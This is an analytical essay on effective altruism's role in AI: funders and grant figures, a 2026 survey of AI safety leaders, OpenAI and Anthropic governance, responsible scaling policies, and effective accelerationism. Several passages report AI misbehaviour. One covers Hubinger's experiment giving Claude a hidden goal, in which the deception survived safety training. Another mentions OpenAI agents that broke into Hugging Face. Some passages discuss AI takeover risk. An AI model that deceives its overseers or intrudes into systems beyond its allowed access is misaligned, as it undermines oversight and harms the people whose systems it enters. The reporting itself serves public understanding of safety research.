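Global health funding may soon exceed AI funding again. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced an average of $1.75 billion a year for the next two years, with $2 billion of the total going to malaria. AI spending would have to rise by about three quarters to match that annual average.

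Both causes compete for some of the same money. One of this year's GiveWell grants gave Malaria Consortium $62.6 million, a little less than Epoch AI's renewal, to distribute more than 16 million bednets in Nigeria. Berger describes the traditional rule as moving money between causes until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. He now wants his staff to think less about marginal dollars and more about creating organisations that can use large sums. AI investments may also help pay for bednets, since Coefficient Giving has promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

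### The other funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these estimates for the main sources of grants, some of which overlap:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
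| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70% of the money in the bulletin's full list in 2025 and should account for a little over half in 2026. The forecast for Longview doubles its growth in the first half of the year, so it could easily be wrong.

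Of these donors, Tallinn comes closest to decelerationism. His priorities include speed limits for AI, certification of data centres, veto committees and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive uses, such as AI tools for healthcare. His fund allocated roughly $34 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to organisations working on AI. Outside recommenders have little time to assess the applications. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate every promising application.

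The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It now gives out only about $3 million a year. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a planned fund that would also support early-stage work. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

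The Future of Life Institute, which organised the best-known call for a pause in 2023, has weaker ties to the movement. Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million about a decade ago, but most of its wealth comes from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. This means it can campaign for things Coefficient Giving would not fund.

Staff at AI companies may soon outspend all these funders. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, so the pledges could now be worth several times more. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports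 that Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to all American philanthropy.

Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. That risk is real for the expected growth in grants but smaller for existing grants, because Moskovitz and the couple's foundation already had about $21 billion in late 2025, when their stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million. They had moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

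Donors' opinions may matter more than their profits. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, favours getting companies to reduce risks in ways "that don't slow them down". According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, groups that want a pause are unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money.

### Sorting the field

The three tests for who counts as an effective altruist can also be applied to kinds of work. The first is who pays for the work. The second is who does it, and whether they came to it through the movement. The third is whether the case for it rests on comparing how much good different uses of money would do, or at least on the catastrophic risks that led effective altruists to AI.

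| Strand | Money | People | Reasoning | Place in effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Coefficient Giving, AI companies | Rationalists, effective altruists, machine-learning researchers | Keeping powerful AI under control | Began largely among rationalists; nonprofits still lean on EA money |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | AI companies, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving | Mostly machine-learning researchers | Detecting deception, but also scientific curiosity and better products | Shared from early on |
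| Evaluation of models | Coefficient Giving, companies, governments | Nonprofit, company and government researchers | Measuring dangerous abilities and forecasting progress | Grew on EA money and has outgrown it |
| Governance | EA-linked donors, plus many unrelated ones | Policy researchers, officials, campaigners | Catastrophe, jobs, child safety, national security | EA built part of it; the politics has outgrown EA |
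| AI welfare | Longview, Macroscopic | Philosophers and a few AI researchers | AI systems might be able to suffer | EA in origin and still mostly EA |
| Company safety teams | AI companies | Many trained on EA-funded programmes | Catastrophe, product safety, reputation | Outgrew EA money but still draws on its people |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Officials and technical staff, some trained with EA money | National security and public safety | Independent, with EA influence |
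| Academic work on bias and reliability | Universities, public research agencies | Computer and social scientists | Harm from systems already in use | Never belonged |

Evaluation is one kind of AI safety work that has spread beyond its funder. In 2024 about half of Coefficient Giving's technical budget, roughly $25 million, went to better tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were soon using some of these tests to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or create a pandemic. Epoch AI still relies on Coefficient Giving, but its *Support us* page lists paid or joint work with xAI, Anthropic, the investment firm Sequoia and the British government. Epoch AI takes no position on AI policy and does not lobby, and its forecasts are equally usable by accelerationist investors and campaigners for a pause.

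Company safety teams show why funding alone is a poor test of whether work belongs to effective altruism. Companies pay the salaries, but many of the staff came through what is now ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). Coefficient Giving first funded the programme in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a student side project at Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Berger, alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. Critics who see effective altruism's influence there have a point, although trainees don't necessarily share the funder's philosophy, and some take the job because they like the research or the pay.

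Academic work on bias and reliability developed separately from effective altruism. A researcher who tests whether a hiring model rejects older applicants may never have considered whether AI could cause human extinction. Many people in this field call themselves AI ethicists and regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. They often want stricter regulation too, so the term "AI safety advocates" in a headline can easily include them.

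Interpretability research has backers both inside and outside effective altruism. Schmidt Sciences, whose wider AI programme also aims to speed up AI, offers academics $300,000 to $1 million to find ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Researchers can do this work without accepting longtermism or wanting AI to arrive later.

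AI welfare is the area that depends most on effective altruist thinking. Someone who already counts a hen's suffering equally with a dog's can ask whether suffering in software should count equally too. Few people outside effective altruism have been willing to fund research on this question, and Longview has a separate fund for digital minds.

### The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The people who run these organisations want more from AI policy than alignment research. The Centre for Effective Altruism holds a small event for leaders in the field called the Summit on Existential Security. The summit's organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

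Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. Some pointed out that "disempowerment" might not be a catastrophe if human values still shaped the future. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

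The 59 agreed most strongly about people misusing AI. Forty-three wanted more resources for preventing someone from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI itself from taking over, though almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States led the list. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, with 15% choosing it, even though it was about to receive Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. These views are consistent if respondents thought technical work mattered but already had more money than the other fields. In their memos, attendees agreed that AI safety was short of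 talented people rather than funds.

This does not show support for slowing down AI, since people who fear an AI-backed dictatorship may well oppose a slowdown. One respondent asked for a slowdown or pause to be its own category and would have given it "much more", but the published results include no vote on it.

One researcher objected that the survey's organisers had chosen many guests from a single cluster of like-minded people and given them essays by its leading members. He said the organisers had then presented the guests' answers as the views of the field, when he guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. Another critic said that the groups around MIRI and PauseAI, as well as academic machine-learning researchers, were clusters with different opinions, though he admitted that he did not know exactly who had been invited. The organisers replied that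 attendees had voted on which essays to feature and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them.

The criticism weakens the survey as a measure of what AI safety researchers believe. A 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers found much longer timelines, with half of the responses placing full automation of work between about 2045 and a date after 2120, though it used a stricter definition and its answers were more than two years older. The criticized survey is more useful as evidence about effective altruism's leaders, because its sample was drawn from the movement's networks. It shows that these leaders take extinction seriously but disagree widely about how likely it is, and that many now worry about what people will do with AI that works as intended.

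### MacAskill's wider agenda

William MacAskill had argued for a similar change a few months earlier, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He thought effective altruism should take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, which in his view involved much more than alignment. He rejected the ideas that the movement's time had passed and that it should retreat to its older causes.

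His list included the welfare and rights of AI systems, the character companies give them, AI-powered persuasion, the concentration of power and the governance of space. The reasoning is that humanity could solve alignment and still end up with a bad future. An obedient AI would help a dictator if told to, and a society that mistook conscious software for tools could mistreat vast numbers of conscious AIs. These problems appeal to effective altruists, who look for neglected causes, because few people work on them.

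Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, replied that some of the problems may be impossible to solve without an AI pause lasting decades. Knowing how to treat AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness that philosophers have sought for centuries. Advanced AI may concentrate power in ways that no policy can prevent. He feared that people who built careers on promising solutions would become overconfident in them and make it harder to agree on a pause later.

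Dai's objection is an as yet untestable prediction about how hard the problems are. Extra researchers might make quick progress on AI persuasion, for example, even if consciousness remains a mystery. But if he is right about even one problem that could ruin the future, MacAskill's agenda gives longtermists a reason to delay AI even after researchers solve alignment.

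## OpenAI and Anthropic: building AI in order to make it safe

Effective altruists who fear advanced AI have also helped build it. Some of their money and recruits went to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and to Anthropic, which makes Claude. They reasoned that a careful company at the front of the field could do more for safety than critics outside it. People who want AI to arrive later often reply that this only added another competitor to the race.

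### The case for a cautious builder

The argument begins with the claim that advanced AI is coming no matter what any one group does. Several companies in more than one country have the money, chips and researchers to build it. An engineer who stays away out of conscience leaves the job to people who worry less, and gives up her chance to influence how they do it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what goes on inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks a careful company can change how its rivals behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies nearly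 always take more interest in it afterwards. There is public evidence of this kind of copying. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add safeguards or stop as its models grow more capable, in September 2023. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Safety research is another reason to build powerful AI. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, to give a version of Claude a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He needed a capable, deceptive model to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. In January 2024 his team reported that deceptive behaviour had survived such training and was most persistent in the largest models. This supports the claim that some safety research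 needs powerful systems, but researchers need only access to them, which a company could grant to outsiders.

Governments also listen to a leading company. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes supporting transparency laws in three states and calls for further rules requiring outside tests and letting the government block models that fail them. Officials benefit from the company's technical knowledge, but they have to consider that it has an interest in rules it can afford to follow and smaller competitors may not.

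Amodei wants the benefits of AI as well as protection from its risks. Financial Express' *Who are Dario and Daniela Amodei?* quotes him saying he gets angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down, because his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He has since called for a slower pace, in September 2026, but still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

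### The charge that each new company adds to the race

An Economist editorial, which Hindustan Times ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, credits effective altruists with helping to start both OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds that they probably sped up AI by creating more laboratories, and so more competition.

The history fits that charge, because people who distrusted the existing AI developers have repeatedly founded new ones. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the danger he saw in AI, as The Standard recounts. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 because they disagreed with its leaders about how to develop the technology, and founded Anthropic the next year. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

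Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, but concedes that being in front also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and drawing others into both races. He considers the safety standards at "the top" badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. He also notes that Amodei admits a company in second place can still set an example.

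In Bostrom's example, a 20% risk falls by a tenth with each year of safety research, so the first year removes two percentage points. By this rough estimate, a cautious company whose competition brings advanced AI forward by a year does good on balance only if its example, research and policy work remove more than two points. If it brings AI forward by only a month, the threshold drops to less than 0.2 points. Nobody has measured how much such a company speeds up AI or how much its work reduces the risk.

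Anthropic's early conduct gives its defenders some support. In 2022 the company had a working version of Claude and kept it private, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off that November by releasing ChatGPT. But Anthropic went on to build frontier models too, and in June 2026 Amodei cited the cyberattack abilities of one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, as an example of the danger such models pose.

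### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The clearest case of effective altruist money going to an AI company is a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw its safety and governance work.

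Open Philanthropy was paying mainly for this partnership. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on risk. They were right about OpenAI's importance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He did not list slower AI development among these goals. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI, although it warned that it could not set out its full thinking.

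The grant doesn't show that effective altruists founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with the company's original strategy of reducing risk by distributing AI widely, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. The Economist's phrase "helped start" fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI.

People at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy already had close personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed as a conflict of interest that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

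Some of OpenAI's safety work in those years also made AI more profitable. Amodei and Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made language models better at following instructions, which helped turn them into a product that millions of people wanted to use.

### Anthropic's founders, investors and staff

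Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, while he was a student, and later explained publicly why he had given $10,000 to a charity that improves access to vaccines. Two other Anthropic founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed it. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 current and former employees who have signed. One is Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles for Claude's behaviour and was once married to William MacAskill. That is a small share of the thousands the company has recruited, but the count leaves out effective altruists who never signed.

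Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal profile summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), more than half of Anthropic's founding team lived at some point in the San Francisco house that the Amodei siblings shared with him. The movement also had links to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose directors of the company. In early 2025, the trust's members included Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell.

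Effective altruists were just as prominent among Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange invested about $500 million the next year. The money that made Anthropic a very large company came later, from investors who had commercial reasons to buy a share, whatever their views on existential risk. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, several venture capital firms and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

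Daniela, like her brother, rejects the label. In 2025 she called it "a bit of an outdated term", and she later compared herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. Some effective altruists found the first remark evasive, given her choice of husband and the source of the company's first funding. The second is fairer. Dario passes the test of funding and probably the test of reasoning. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he and his co-founder Jared Kaplan spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. But he has a right to say which movements he belongs to, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists.

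Anthropic's founders have had a large financial stake in the company's growth since it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price of $83, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, and the founders would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

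Charities also have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the sale, into a fund for public benefit, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half. Anthropic also matches shares that about half of its staff have pledged to charity, giving three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees. An employee who intends to give everything away can therefore still have a strong reason to want the share price to rise, and may find it easier to believe that continuing to build AI is right. OpenAI has a similar problem, because its charitable foundation owns a large stake in the company.

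### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. In its announcement, the board said that he was "not consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work, but it gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

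Many accelerationists saw Altman's firing as an attack on progress by effective altruists. Io Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, quotes a young entrepreneur who called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo" that same evening. They had some evidence for this view. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Another, Tasha McCauley, had sat on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. A few weeks earlier, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back, and Altman had objected to it. After the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, and appointed an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had publicly said that AI development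 should be much slower.

However, removing Altman required votes from outside the movement. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so the other four all had to agree. Two of those four, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were not known as effective altruists. Shear said that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

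Later accounts are consistent with this. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. An inside source told Dodds that the directors feared Altman was making it impossible for them to supervise the company.

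The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and reported in March 2024. It found that the previous board had dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, and the review took place under a board formed as part of the deal for Altman's return. Still, the finding about motive agrees with what Toner and Sutskever said, and they had no reason to protect him.

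The directors and Altman were fighting over whether a nonprofit board could oversee its chief executive, so "effective altruists against accelerationists" describes the firing poorly, though it fairly describes how people argued about it afterwards. Safety raised the stakes because the board's duty was to humanity, not investors. But two of the charges against Altman, that he misled the directors and that he hid a financial interest, would have troubled any company's board. Altman was also not simply an accelerationist, since six months before the firing he had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

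The episode weakened the case for the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence over OpenAI's governance, but Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife helped found a competitor. When the board used its strongest power, the employees and Microsoft undid the decision within days.

### Responsible scaling policies as a conditional pause

A responsible scaling policy was meant to restrain a company without relying on its board's courage. The company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need strong protection against misuse and theft of the model before going ahead.

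Karnofsky set out the case in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He first disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced systems soon and on their current path. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if everyone shared his views. His ideal pause would cover larger models, new chip production and better algorithms, and it might last decades, with short steps forward in between.

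He feared that a pause would be only partial, so he did not campaign for one. If only some countries stopped, researchers might move abroad. If a ban covered large training runs but left chips and algorithms alone, progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended. He thought an American moratorium on models larger than the current best would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first. He opposed one that rested on executive orders the next president would probably cancel.

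Responsible scaling policies appealed to Karnofsky because people who disagreed about the danger could all agree to them. Someone who thinks catastrophic AI is fifty years away loses little by promising to stop development if it appears sooner. Karnofsky hoped such promises would get companies and governments used to the idea that a pause might become necessary. He also wrote that company policies would not be enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter.

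One reader replied that polls already showed public support for a strict global pause, so there was less need to compromise with the industry. Another doubted that the support would survive a halt to chip production, which could dismantle companies such as Nvidia. A third found Karnofsky's fears very close to his own, but wondered how much the conflict of interest explained why they led Karnofsky to a company policy instead of an immediate pause. Outsiders can't settle that question, but they can judge Karnofsky's argument without knowing his motives, because it depends on whether companies keep such promises when they become expensive.

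### What remains of the promise to stop

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that the danger depends on all developers together. If it stopped while careless rivals carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises delay only in certain circumstances:

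| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
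| A close race with at least one careless rival | No commitment to delay |

("Highly capable" here means able to speed up AI research so much that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one.)

The last row describes the situation in which a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice, and the one that people who fear a race think about most. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent and resembles Karnofsky's worry about a partial pause. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. It admitted in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

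Semafor reports that a board member defended the change as more flexible than tying the company to the mast. Employees had used the same image to assure at least one outside critic that the old policy was binding. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

Anthropic also required itself to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, for some of the most capable models, to let outside experts review it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks its rivals pose anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but its updates of April and May did not restore the old commitment.

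Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. Its executives have voluntarily accepted some delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company put off the early training of its next model by six weeks.

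OpenAI has also made and loosened promises. In its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, left for Anthropic and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI said it could adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. So companies can loosen their standards in response to one another as well as tighten them.

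OpenAI also sometimes holds models back. On 28 September 2026 it scrapped plans to release its latest model, which had appeared too dangerous in testing. As at Anthropic, the company making the decision was the one that stood to lose money from it. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

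## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The accelerationists who saw Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI as an attack on progress already had their own movement. Effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", began on Twitter in 2022 in opposition to effective altruism. But its founders hope for a future much like the one in Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper, with minds spread across the stars.

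### An argument from physics

In May 2022 a pseudonymous account called Beff Jezos announced the movement. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. The word was already used by readers of Nick Land, a British philosopher who saw capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society.

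In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. In an interview that month, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he had started e/acc because pessimism about the future was spreading online. He thinks such beliefs help bring about what they predict, so he set out to engineer an optimism that would spread as easily. Jokes were part of the method because critics look silly when they respond to them seriously. Verdon also had a commercial interest in AI by then, since his company, Extropic, had raised $14.1 million to build a new kind of AI hardware.

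The founders set out their reasoning in the summer of 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies matter continuously supplied with energy from an outside source. Other things being equal, such matter tends towards arrangements that absorb a lot of energy and give it off as heat, as a colony of algae does in sunlight. Jezos and bayeslord think this is why life exists and reproduces, since more living things use up energy faster. They treat evolution as a special case of the same process and intelligence as a quicker form of it, because an animal that notices patterns finds food sooner.

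They extend the idea to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms". These compete for resources, and a market moves the resources to whichever uses them best. In that sense, they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land.

Their distrust of central control rests partly on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They infer that a society adapts fastest when many companies and governments try different things, and that regulation slows adaptation by making everyone do the same thing. They add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and on late, distorted information. Verdon compares spreading control with the way engineers of quantum computers spread information over many parts so that no single fault can destroy it. He thought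 OpenAI had nearly collapsed in 2023 because it lacked that protection, so a few directors could bring it down.

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation capture more energy and turn it into something useful. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale. He defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation as one that uses its star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation as one that uses a galaxy's. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts and would need roughly 9,000 times as much to reach Type I. The movement's nearer-term goals are nuclear power, economic and population growth, space travel and AGI.

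### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help the process along. One reader of the founders' notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because he believes it is the will of the universe that her body feed younger living things. Few people would accept that reason, even if the doctor were right about the nitrogen cycle.

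Nobody would need a movement to promote growth if thermodynamics made it inevitable. Verdon fears that people can slow growth down, and if they can, the thermodynamic tendency leaves them free to decide how fast to go.

The physics is also weaker than the founders suggest. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay posted on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but disputes e/acc's interpretation of it. England assumed a system that receives usable energy from outside. The Earth gets it from the Sun, but the universe as a whole, as far as anyone knows, gets none. His equation has four terms, and only one favours arrangements that give off more heat on average. Another favours whatever is closest to thermal equilibrium, which for a tree means rotting. Sunlight also turns into heat without life. Mercury has none, yet it absorbs and radiates roughly as much solar energy as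 the Earth.

If the aim were to produce as much entropy as possible, the best policy would be to throw things into black holes. Supermassive black holes contain more than 10²³ times as much entropy as all the stars. Dropping nutrients into even a small black hole creates more entropy than bacteria could by feeding on them for any number of generations.

Jezos and bayeslord could reply that they care about what civilisation gets from its energy, and they do write of converting it to "utility". That is a better position, but the moral argument then depends entirely on what counts as "utility", and thermodynamics gives no reason to value a hospital above a casino. Fisher's theorem doesn't help either, because fitness means success at reproducing, so bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics become fitter.

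Verdon came close to granting this in the interview when he described the core thesis of e/acc as the belief that the process that produced us is good and that we should keep it going. Many people would agree, but that is a value judgement they can hold without knowing any physics.

### Verdon on the risk of catastrophe

Supporters of e/acc generally treat the risk of human extinction from AI as negligible. Verdon, however, refuses to estimate it, because he considers society too chaotic for anybody to calculate such odds and thinks evolution has biased us towards imagining frightening futures. When he asks people who fear AI to describe the chain of events that would lead to disaster, he often finds a very unlikely step. His complaint about false precision is reasonable, but it also undermines his own forecast, in the same interview, that the laws of physics imply the future will, statistically,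 be better and grander.

He expects markets to make AI safe because customers won't buy systems that do unwanted things, and he thinks whoever deploys a harmful system should be liable for the damage. He compares this to how people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the useful ones. When Lex Fridman asked him in an interview about a proposal that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, he called the figure arbitrary. He thought outside auditors would appear anyway, because buyers would want them.

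That could work well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but not for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company responsible, because the victims could never collect damages. After extinction, there would be no one left to compensate. The comparison with dogs also assumes that people keep doing the breeding. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Verdon that AI development resembles evolution, but argues that natural selection will favour AI systems over people.

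Verdon does fear one catastrophe, in which a few large companies and a government keep AI to themselves and use it to control everyone else. He wants freely available, open-source models to stay close behind the best private ones so that no such group can monopolise the technology. Many effective altruists share this fear, as the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders showed. They disagree with Verdon about the remedy, because he sees safety rules as the most likely route to that kind of control and calls safety "the perfect cover" for centralising power.

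### Marc Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took similar ideas to a much larger audience. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he promised every child an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant, and called the development and spread of AI a moral obligation. He dismissed the fear that AI will decide to kill people as a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code and has no more wants than a toaster.

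In notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs accused Andreessen of a bait-and-switch because he treats AI as infinitely compassionate when listing its benefits but as mere code when somebody mentions danger. The argument also fails because a system needn't be alive to act as if it had goals. A chess program plays to win, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted as if they had a goal.

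Andreessen's better question was what observation would prove the pessimists wrong. Researchers have since answered part of it with experiments that could have produced the opposite result, such as Evan Hubinger's on deception in Claude. Nobody has a comparable test for the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone.

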